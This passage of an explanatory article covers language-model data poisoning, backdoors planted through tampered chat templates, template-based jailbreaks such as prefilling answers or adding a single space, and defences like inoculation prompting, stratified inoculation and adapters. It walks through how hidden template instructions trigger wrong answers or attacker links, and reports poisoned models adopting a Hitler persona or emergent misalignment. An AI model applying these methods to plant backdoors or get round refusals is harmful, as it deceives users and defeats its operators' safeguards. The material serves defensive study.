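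Very large amounts of clean data can weaken even this poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect faded as the number of clean lists rose from 50,000 to 200,000. The researchers connect this with the batch, the group of examples the model processes before each weight update. The effect disappeared when a batch contained fewer than about one poisoned list on average. Yet Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with one example per batch, and fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000 were enough to poison it. An untested explanation is that the model can learn from a visible German answer in a single step, while the faint signal in a list of numbers may need many other examples in the same batch to average out the noise.

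The penalty's role is the least settled part. In the formula, a stronger penalty always weakens the backdoor. In the small version with 1,000 clean examples, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lowers the trigger weight from 0.99 to 0.48. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found the opposite for hidden preferences without a trigger. They trained models on 25,800 number lists generated by a copy that had been told to love cats. The model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 87% after training with LoRA at rank 1, its most restricted form. Direct penalties on weight changes also strengthened the preference. Training on more distinct lists did too, but repeating a small set did not.

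All of those lists were poisoned, so Feng and colleagues did not test the effect of adding clean data for contrast. They suggest that restrictions on training favour simple solutions, and that a general preference is simpler than a detailed account of the numbers. More distinct data alone cannot explain the German answers, because 100,000 different poisoned lists had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. The studies also had different results with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler way of updating weights than the usual one. Clarke and colleagues got no German answers with it, but concede that those models may not have trained enough. Feng and colleagues found that it does transmit a preference when there is enough data.

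### Testing a batch on its own

Suppose the kitchenware shop buys 5,000 conversations from a contractor and checks them by fine-tuning a model on them alone. If the batch behaves like the number lists, that model will pass every test. But when the shop adds the batch to 100,000 of its own conversations on similar subjects and in the same layout, a model trained on the mixture will learn the backdoor. The contrast comes from the shop's own conversations, so the contractor doesn't need to supply it, and a review of those conversations would find nothing wrong.

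Padding the batch with a public instruction dataset would not make the test reliable, since general instructions produced no German answers in the number experiment. A scaled-down copy of the mixture could also mislead. A twentieth of the data would contain 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean conversations. The percentage of poisoned data would stay the same, but 250 is fewer than the 400 lists that had no effect on Qwen3-8B.

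A better test compares a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on everything except the batch. The shop would need to ask both models ordinary questions that include whatever sets the batch apart, such as a system prompt or a recurring name. This takes two full training runs for each suspicious batch, and it works only if the shop notices the right feature. For a poison without a trigger, like the one in *Phantom Transfer*, testing the batch alone is more likely to overstate the danger, because the rest of the data would dilute the poison.

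## What can a tampered chat template do without any poisoned data?

A chat template can contain a backdoor even if the model has not been poisoned. The template is a program that runs at every request and can test conditions and insert text, so anyone who edits it can add an instruction that the user never sees.

Suppose the kitchenware shop downloads a model with an altered template. Whenever a customer's message contains the word "refund", the template adds "Answer in German" to the system prompt. Neither the customer nor the shop wrote that line, but the model follows it as it would any other system prompt.

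Altered files can spread easily because people often use files that the original developers didn't make. Volunteers convert many models into GGUF, a format that puts the compressed weights and the template in a single file. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

### Hidden instructions in eighteen models

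Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with both the original and the altered template, each with and without a trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent, and one model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

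In another test, the template told the models to include a link chosen by the attacker. The link appeared in 90% of answers when in plain view, 81% when placed in a part of the answer that readers don't normally see, and 67% when encoded. It never appeared without the trigger. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 80%, which is true of the first two versions but not the encoded one.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, but Qwen3-4B's fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. Qwen3-4B still included the visible link every time, so it was not generally resistant to hidden instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but they have not shown that one causes the other.

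Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so it can't affect ordinary answers. The small differences the researchers measured, which averaged 1.7 percentage points, must come from random variation or from adding the trigger phrase to requests that used the original template.

The attack also worked on agents. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the altered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 60.9% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9%, compared with at most 0.8% without the trigger. Qwen3-8B did so in only 19.2%. In the remaining cases it rarely refused, and usually focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning.

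A defence that marks text from outside sources as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the template had put the instruction in the system prompt. On a second benchmark, another defence cut the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. The abstract's claim that the attack bypassed every defence is therefore too strong, but no defence was both effective and usable.

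### BadTemplate

In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the template adds the same instruction to every request, directing the model to give a specified label to any text that contains the trigger. The model therefore has to check for the trigger itself. The attack had a success rate of up to 100% in six open models and three commercial ones.

The test texts included some for which the attacker's label was already correct. A model that ignored the trigger and labelled every text correctly would therefore score 50% with two labels and 25% with four. Some of the results with a single word as the trigger are no better than that:

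| Model and task | Score if the trigger has no effect | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, four news topics | 25.0% | 99.97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 7.1% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-Small, four news topics | 25.0% | 49.4% |
| Phi-3.5, positive or negative reviews | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-Small, six kinds of product | 16.7% | 16.6% |

Success rates on the commercial models ranged from 91% to 100%. The researchers could not edit those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt instead. The result shows that the models follow such an instruction, but not that an outsider could insert it.

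An instruction that is always present can also affect inputs without the trigger. Accuracy on these inputs changed little in most tests, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

### How this differs from poisoned data

A tampered template and a set of poisoned examples can produce the same German answers, but they leave the attacker's work in different places:

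| | Tampered template | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The program that formats each request | The training examples |
| Do the model's weights change? | No | Yes, when someone trains on the data |
| Does the behaviour disappear when the original template is restored? | Yes | Usually not |
| Who can check for the alteration directly? | Anyone who has the model file | Only people who have the training data |

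Restoring the original template removes the hidden instruction, and the behaviour stops because the model never learned it. A poisoned model keeps what it learned after such a change, and even the turn-number backdoors that rely on template markers mostly survived a change of role names. If the shop's assistant starts answering in German, the shop can repeat the conversation with the developer's template. If the German disappears, the template was probably responsible.

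Pillar Security, where two of the researchers on the 18-model study work, warns in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that a model's web page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Anyone checking the template therefore has to read the one in the downloaded file. This can be tedious, since the altered part may take up fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred.

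An attacker could also combine the two attacks, though neither study tested this. Fine-tuning software uses the chat template to build training sequences, so a developer who uses a tampered template might train the model on text that isn't in the stored dataset.

### A format that binds only the model

The user can also interfere with the format. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed in *ChatBug* that fine-tuning trains a model on a rigid format that users don't have to follow. A user who controls the whole token sequence can leave out the markers, replace them, or write the beginning of the model's answer. Someone running an open model on their own computer has this control, while a commercial service usually applies the template itself.

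The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to each of four open models and used a safety classifier to count the harmful answers:

| What the user changes | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Removes all the markers | 40.4% | 55.6% | 12.7% | 50.0% |
| Uses ChatML's markers instead | 37.9% | 9.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Writes the first words of the answer | 89.4% | 83.8% | 36.4% | 84.2% |

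Removing the format weakened every model's refusals, but replacing it with another complete format had much less effect on three of the four. Mistral gave fewer harmful answers with the unfamiliar markers. Refusals in those three models seem to depend more on a recognisable chat structure than on the exact markers.

Starting the answer for the model worked best, which fits earlier evidence that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens. Jiang and colleagues also tested four commercial models of the time. Versions of this attack worked on all four, although two of the services didn't let users change the markers.

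Training on examples of the attacks largely fixed the problem in Vicuna. After 20 passes over the data, each attack produced harmful answers at most 6.4% of the time. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss, though it is only about 4%. They tested the model on the same kinds of attack it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other changes to the format.

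### One extra space

An even smaller change could undo refusals in some older models. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered by mistake that adding one space to the end of Vicuna's template made it answer harmful requests. They then tested eight small open models on 100 harmful requests each:

| Model | Not refused, normal template | Not refused, one space added |
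|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. When they checked 80 answers by hand, this method had classified 74 correctly.

The proposed explanation is how models split text into tokens. A space between two words usually becomes part of the next word's token, so a space on its own is rare in the training text. When one does occur, a number most often follows it. A template that ends in a lone space therefore leads many models to begin with a number, as if starting a list, instead of refusing. The space barely changed the two Llama models' predictions for the first token, and they kept refusing.

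### Newer models

The safety of newer models can still depend on the template. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the template from three sets of harmful requests to small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-4B's average rate of safe responses fell from 70.8% to 57.0%. Most of the fall came from one set, where the rate dropped from 93.0% to 65.2%.

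Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 were, on average, almost as safe without the template as with it, but they were not very safe in either case. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, both were safer with the template than without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to link refusals to the template, because safety training examples usually include it. This would be another accidental link between form and behaviour, like those in Tülu 3, although here the developers want the behaviour.

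To weaken the link, they trained the models to give the same safe answer when the template's tokens were hidden from them. They also added harmless requests containing alarming words, so that the models would refuse fewer legitimate questions. The results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model show that these two changes had different effects:

| Safety fine-tuning | Safe responses with template | Safe responses without template | Gap in points |
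|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 77.4% | 12.8 |
| With template-hiding only | 91.1% | 86.2% | 4.8 |
| With both changes | 86.1% | 82.5% | 3.6 |

Template-hiding made the model safer without the template and no less safe with it. The full method had the smallest gap between the two conditions, but partly because the model became less safe with the template. The gap is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is reported alongside the rates with and without the template. The method was less effective for Qwen3-4B, where the gap after supervised fine-tuning shrank only from 15.8 to 12.9 points. With reinforcement learning, that model's gap shrank more, from 13.5 to 5.4 points.

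Deliberate changes to the template can do much more damage than removing it. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searched for small template changes that broke refusals in 12 open models, and reports an average success rate of 98.2% with a loss of only 1.1% in accuracy. Because the search selected for changes that worked, the success rate does not show how often an accidental change would break refusals.

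Protection against users who type template markers into their messages also has gaps. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. It found that a standard safeguard, which turns such markers into ordinary text, misses some of them, including ones that set off tool calls and written reasoning. Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have no markers of the kind the safeguard misses.

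### Checking where a template came from

A company can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that shows every line that differs. People often edit templates to add their own system prompt or fix a formatting problem, so a difference does not prove tampering. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider the comparison impractical on a large scale.

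A survey of published models suggests that reviewing their templates may be manageable. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study from the software company Splunk, collected data from about 156,000 GGUF files listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth reading, and none was malicious. Hodgkinson concludes that the risk is plausible but "currently unexploited".

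That survey probably missed many files. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million files, or about ten per model page, while Hodgkinson's sample was only about large enough to cover one per page. An attacker could alter just one of the ten. Even so, a large platform could manage to read all 3,130 distinct templates in the larger count, which would take about 520 hours at ten minutes each. After that, it would only have to check new ones.

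Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about the altered templates in either backdoor study. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge their altered templates, and it flagged them in only 15 of 200 attempts, though a newer model might do better.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio said that users are responsible for the models they download.

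Provenance records would help with files that pass through several hands. In ordinary software, a cryptographic signature can show who built a program and whether anyone has changed it since. GGUF files circulate without such signatures. A signature would let the shop confirm that a template came from the model's developer, but not that the template was safe.

### Using the template for protection

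The template's position also makes it useful to defenders. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that removed role markers from users' messages and labelled those messages as untrusted. They tested seven models on 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary questions each. These are the average refusal rates for the malicious prompts, calculated from the results for each model:

| Protection | Malicious prompts refused |
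|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| Safety system prompt | 67.1% |
| Safety template | 69.4% |
| Both | 73.4% |

The researchers report an average rise of 12.5 percentage points with both protections combined, but the results for individual models give 12.3 points for the combination and 8.3 for the template alone. The models refused almost none of the ordinary questions.

Combining the template and the system prompt did not always work best. Llama 3.1 refused 63% of malicious prompts with both protections, 70% with the template alone and 73% with the system prompt alone. Each model was tested on only 100 prompts, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

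A safety template protects a service against its users if the service controls the template. It does not protect against someone who tampers with the template, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can remove it.

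## Can defenders neutralise a poison by changing the prompts in the training data?

Defenders can also link a behaviour to a system prompt, by adding or replacing system prompts in the training data without changing the questions and answers. The kitchenware shop could put "You always answer in German" at the start of every suspicious conversation. If the model links answering in German to that instruction, and the shop never uses the instruction with customers, customers should get English replies.

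A defender can also do the reverse and link a desired behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, to a prompt that will appear in every real conversation. Both defences change what the model reads before the answer, whereas computing the loss over the whole sequence weakened the poem poison without changing any text.

### Two methods from 2024

"Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" was an early method for preserving refusals when a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. The developer leaves the safety prompt out of the training examples and adds it at deployment, contrary to the usual advice to use the same format for both. Fine-tuning should weaken refusals most under the prompt used in training, so a safety prompt that was absent from training should keep more of its effect. The researchers who proposed the method found that it led to far fewer unsafe answers in versions of Llama 2, Mistral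 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on mathematics problems, medical conversations and general instructions.

Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment deals with a customer who uploads harmful examples to a fine-tuning service. The service doesn't have to find those examples. It adds a few examples of safe answers to harmful requests, each starting with the same secret text, and later puts that text before every user's message. In effect, the service plants a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmful requests when the secret text is present. Adding as few as 11 of these examples made maliciously fine-tuned models about as safe as the originals, with no loss of ordinary performance.

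Both methods leave the damage in the model and suppress it with a prompt. Like a safety template, they therefore protect only a service that controls the whole input. The later experiments that removed chat templates support the premise that refusals can depend on familiar surrounding text. But those experiments tested neither of the 2024 methods, and the models in the original tests are now old. More recent work has mostly linked the unwanted behaviour to a prompt and then removed the prompt.

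### Asking for the behaviour during training

An inoculation prompt is an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, added to training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the idea on harmless habits. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later requests in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

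The method also worked when the two habits appeared in different examples. After training on answers that were half Spanish and half French, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples made the model reliably answer in French.

The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising. For a single token, the push that training gives to the model's score for the correct answer is proportional to

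$$1 - p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model already gave that token. Suppose the shop's model has a 1% chance of starting a reply in German. The push towards German is then 0.99. If the system prompt asks for German and raises the chance to 98%, the push is only 0.02, about a fiftieth as large. The model has little left to learn about German, so it has little reason to start using it everywhere.

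If this explanation is right, the prompt's meaning should matter, and a distinctive but irrelevant string should not work. Tan and colleagues tested this with the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious prevented most of the misalignment, as did one mentioning subtle errors in its code. A similar prompt that did not mention errors failed, as did an unrelated string of symbols.

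Another experiment kept the prompts the same and changed only what the model associated with them. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers, all with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, the same fine-tuning made it answer in German under the Bob prompt too. This is good evidence that inoculation depends on what the model associates with a prompt, although a version with capital letters worked less well.

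Single words can also matter. Prompts containing "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective. In a test with number lists from a model with a preference for owls, a prompt about hating owls blocked the hidden preference, but a prompt about loving birds did not. For poisons that readers can't see in the data, naming the exact subject, such as owls, may therefore matter more than describing the behaviour correctly.

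The method takes little work because it needs no new answers or changes to the training software. It can also weaken behaviours the developer wants. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the wanted combination of English and capital letters appeared in 35% of answers under one neutral system prompt and 75% under another. General knowledge was no worse than after training without inoculation.

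Inoculation also suppresses only what the prompt describes. The models inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The experiment was meant to preserve that skill, but a developer worried mainly about insecure code would need a different prompt.

### A backdoor the defender has not found

In these experiments, the developer knew what was wrong with the data. Tan and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they assumed the developer did not know the trigger or which examples contained it. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a fixed trigger string in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. A model trained on this data gave misaligned answers to general questions when the string was present and behaved normally otherwise.

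The researchers then gave all 12,000 examples the same system prompt, which described an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains "an unusual token" and is otherwise helpful. This made the real trigger largely ineffective under neutral system prompts. A vaguer prompt that mentioned only an unspecified unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token also worked. Prompts that described the assistant as evil or unusual without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

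A developer could therefore apply the defence without sorting the data, but would still have to guess what kind of trigger to describe. The phrase "unusual token" does not describe a turn number, a long conversation or a common first name, and nobody has tested whether a broader description would cover them. Half of the examples in this dataset were poisoned, compared with about 1% in the poem experiments. At 1%, the prompt would wrongly describe nearly every conversation it accompanied, and the model might learn to ignore it.

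### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The main objection to inoculation is that it can turn the training prompt into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". As in the earlier work, the models behaved well without a system prompt, but they gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time, depending on the prompt, when the system prompt described a truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. These harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that even "You write secure code" could bring some misalignment back.

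The objection is strongest for the backdoor made of 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, with a formatting instruction as the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their name, always with the formatting instruction present:

| System prompt during the test | Not inoculated | Inoculated |
|---|---|---|
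| None | 31% answer "Hitler" | at most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | nearly 100% |

In the inoculated models, the sentence that had cancelled the backdoor in the ordinary poisoned model triggered it almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original sentence. With a prompt about being funny when roleplaying, the persona appeared in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others that differed only in the random seed.

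Inoculation failed outright in one of the ten models, and the averages for the other prompts exclude that model. A developer could not discard a failed model as easily, because they would need to know the formatting instruction to discover the failure.

A second inoculation prompt, which asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question, worked much better. Without a system prompt, none of the models called itself Hitler. The persona came back only with the exact prompt, which produced it 90% of the time, or with close paraphrases. A more specific request may leave fewer accidental triggers, but Dubiński and colleagues tried only two prompts and warn against generalising from them.

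The meaning of the prompt largely determines whether inoculation suppresses a behaviour, but an instruction with the opposite meaning can still bring the behaviour back if its wording or form is similar to the training prompt's. A developer who adds "Never do X" to a service's system prompt as a precaution could therefore make X more likely.

### The model's own answers and its reasoning

The size of this problem depends on who wrote the training answers. Answers written by another model or a person differ from what the model would have said under the inoculation prompt, so the model has to learn the difference during training. It has much less to learn if it wrote the answers itself under that prompt.

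Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 6,000 trivia questions and obviously wrong answers. The inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and normal behaviour otherwise. They trained each model on its own wrong answers or on another model's, then measured misaligned answers to general questions under the same prompt. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in which the user asked for insecure code as teaching material, and the test used similar classroom wording.

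| Model and data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 also gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite versions of the trivia prompt when it had trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B hardly benefited in this comparison, but it did in a later one, for which the researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five groups by how probable they were to the model being trained. With the most probable group, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 0.2% for DeepSeek and 2.7% for Qwen. With the fourth group, it rose to 8.7% and 15.8%. How probable an answer is to the model therefore seems to matter more than its source.

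Written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason before giving its wrong answers and trained DeepSeek on the results. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when the data included the reasoning and 6.3% when they deleted it. They suggest the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants to play a game.

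They also compare both figures with the earlier 18.4% and suggest that even the empty reasoning markers helped. That comparison is less reliable because the answers differed in length. They say the earlier dataset kept only answers of up to eight words, while the new one kept only answers of at least 20. The fall from 6.3% to 3.1% is better evidence because the final answers were the same.

These findings may explain why Anthropic has had more success with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and writes out its reasoning. The findings are less useful to a developer who receives poisoned data from a contributor, because the contributor wrote those answers. A developer willing to have the model rewrite them all could simply ask it for good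 ones.

### Inoculating only part of the data

Another response is to show the model what to do without the inoculation prompt during training. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues call this stratified inoculation in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). The developer picks a small group of examples that are almost certainly clean and repeats them under many system prompts, without the inoculation prompt. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, the clean group was 5% of the dataset, and repetition raised it to 25% of what the model saw in training.

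A small invented dataset shows the difference. The kitchenware shop has 100 conversations. In all of them the assistant asks for the order number, which the shop wants. In 95 the reply is in German, which it does not want, and in five the reply is in English. Three cues could predict what the assistant does, and the model's tendency towards a behaviour is the sum of the weights of the cues present:

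$$P = w_{\text{any}} + w_{\text{form}} + w_{\text{request}}$$

The first cue is present in every conversation, the second when a system prompt begins with "You always", and the third when the prompt asks for German. Before training, the third cue has a weight of 0.7 for German, because the model usually obeys that request, and every other weight is 0. Assume that training fits the data as well as it can with the smallest total squared change in the weights.

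In plain training, the conversations have no system prompt, so only the first cue is available. Its weight becomes 0.95 for German and 1 for asking for the order number.

When every example is inoculated, all 100 conversations begin with "You always answer in German", and all three cues are always present. The request already contributes 0.7, so the weights need to add only 0.25 to reach 0.95. The smallest change splits this equally, adding about 0.083 to each cue's weight. But the order number starts from 0, so its three weights become 0.333 each.

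In stratified inoculation, 75 of the German conversations keep the prompt requesting German. The five English conversations appear five times each, with some copies having no system prompt and others having one like "You always answer politely". German must now have a weight of 0 for the first cue, because it never appears without a prompt, and 0 for the second, because it never appears with the polite prompt. The request for German therefore gets the full weight of 1. The order number appears in every case, so its whole weight goes to the first cue.

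| Behaviour and system prompt in use | Plain | Inoculation for all | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, no system prompt | 95% | 8% | 0% |
| German, "You always answer politely" | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| German, "You always answer in German" | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Asks for order number, no system prompt | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Plain training ties the German to every conversation. Inoculation ties most of it to the request instead, but some remains tied to the form of the prompt and some to conversations in general. It also leaves two thirds of the useful habit tied to the prompt that the shop plans to remove. Stratified inoculation separates the German from the useful habit. The same arithmetic shows why the model's own answers are safer: if a request already produced German 95% of the time, there would be nothing left to spread to the other cues.

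Which prompts the clean examples use also matters. If the five English conversations never had a system prompt, the first German weight would still be 0, but the training data would not distinguish the effect of the prompt's form from that of the request. The two would share the missing 0.3, and the polite prompt would produce German 15% of the time, hardly better than the 17% from ordinary inoculation.

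### What stratification improved

Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with French as the wanted habit and capital letters as the unwanted one. These are the results with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant":

| Training | French score out of 100 | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.9% |
| Plain, 5% clean | 32.0 | 83.0% |
| Inoculation for all | 52.9 | 11.5% |
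| Stratified | 71.2 | 4.7% |
| Plain, all clean | 67.1 | 4.6% |

The toy calculation does not predict the low French score after plain training. But in the other five experiments, plain training preserved more of the wanted habit than ordinary inoculation did, as the calculation suggests.

Stratified inoculation had a larger advantage across six kinds of prompt that did not ask for capitals, including negations and prompts with a similar structure. On average, 31.1% of letters were capitals after ordinary inoculation and 5.2% after stratified inoculation. Variety in the prompts accounted for much of the difference. When the clean examples were not repeated, 28.9% of letters were capitals if those examples all had the same neutral prompt, and 9.8% if their prompts varied.

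The other experiments used flattery, poetic style and three kinds of dangerous advice as the unwanted habit. Scores run from 0 to 100 and average over the same six kinds of prompt:

| Unwanted habit | Inoculation for all | Stratified | Plain, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
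| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation did better than ordinary inoculation in every case, but the financial result is still far from safe. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% with the financial data, from 11.0% to 2.1% with the sports data, and from 29.3% to 10.6% with the medical data.

A simpler option is to discard the suspect data and train only on the clean 5%. Averaged over the six experiments, this suppressed the unwanted habit about as well as stratified inoculation, but the models learned only 56% as much of the wanted habit as with a full clean dataset, compared with 97% under stratified inoculation. Repeating the clean examples for as many steps as full training raised the 56% to 91% and suppressed the unwanted habit further, but it also made 287 of one model's 600 answers to financial questions unusable. Stratified inoculation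 is therefore most useful when the suspect examples also teach something the developer needs.

In these datasets, 95% of the examples showed the unwanted habit, but in most poisoned datasets the share is much smaller. A developer with ten poisoned conversations among a thousand has plenty of clean data but doesn't know which conversations are poisoned. Treating bad examples as clean strengthens the habit. When 5% of the supposedly clean group was bad, the average score for the unwanted habit rose from 22.4 to 29.7, and at 25% it reached 43.8. This happens because the method repeats each example in that group about five times under varied prompts, which teaches the model to show the behaviour everywhere. Inoculating clean examples by mistake did almost no harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure.

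### What remains behind the prompt

Stratified inoculation does not remove the behaviour. In the French experiment, 90.6% of letters were still capitals when the original inoculation prompt was used, although other requests for capitals produced only 14.0%. Training on clean examples without the prompt can even strengthen the behaviour when the prompt is used, as Clarke and colleagues found when the behaviour was exploiting grading rules.

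Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this remaining link by giving some of the inoculated examples clean answers. The unwanted behaviour under the prompt then fell roughly in proportion to the share of examples that still showed it, and replacing half of them left much of it in place. In another version, the prompt asked for the behaviour only when a password was present, and clean examples with wrong passwords taught the model to ignore those. Wrong passwords then triggered the behaviour much less than the right one did. A service could delete the password from users' messages, but someone with the password and their own copy of the model could still trigger the behaviour.

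Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA, a small removable set of weight corrections. They first train this LoRA on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour. They then attach it to the model, keep it fixed and train a second LoRA on the real dataset. Because the first LoRA already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. After training, they discard the first and keep the second.

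The adapters also work for behaviours that a prompt cannot produce. In one experiment, every training answer was in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model did not know. An instruction to use the cipher had no useful effect, so inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning it. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

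The adapters also left fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. After inoculation prompting, prompts that negated the original, copied its structure or shared its keywords often brought the unwanted behaviour back. With the simplest adapter, this happened less often and much more weakly, but the model also kept less of the wanted behaviour. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but they suppressed the unwanted behaviour less and left more accidental triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered the best compromises, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

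Developers need to know more about the poison to use the adapters than to write a prompt. They have to collect or generate examples of the unwanted behaviour, 5,000 of them in one experiment, and train twice. If they suspected a backdoor but didn't know what behaviour it triggered, they would have no examples for training the first adapter, whereas the vague prompt about an "unusual token" still gave some protection.

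## Do filtering, rewriting and auditing catch poisons carried by form?

To inoculate a model, a developer needs at least a guess about what the poison does. Without one, the developer can filter or rewrite the data before training, search the trained model for odd behaviour, and try to remove any backdoor with further training. Most tools for these steps are designed to find suspicious text, and some cannot detect turn numbers, layouts or lengths at all.

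### Filters and paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues tested data defences against the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, such as a fondness for Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They count 11 defences, including a control that deletes a random 10% of the examples. Two filters compared the dataset's word frequencies with those of a reference set, and two used a language model as a judge. One filter of each kind used detailed information about the attack that a real developer wouldn't have. Another defence paraphrased every answer. Four looked for outliers among embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The last was a classifier trained on samples of the poison.

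The word-frequency filters and the judges caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The versions without inside information also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they barely distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. Both caught every example of an older poison that contained a conspicuous string.

The researchers then trained models on the defended data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourites. These are the average rates at which the models named the planted favourite, calculated from the results for four targets:

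| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 56.8% | 59.8% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 52.0% | 50.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 39.0% | 32.5% |

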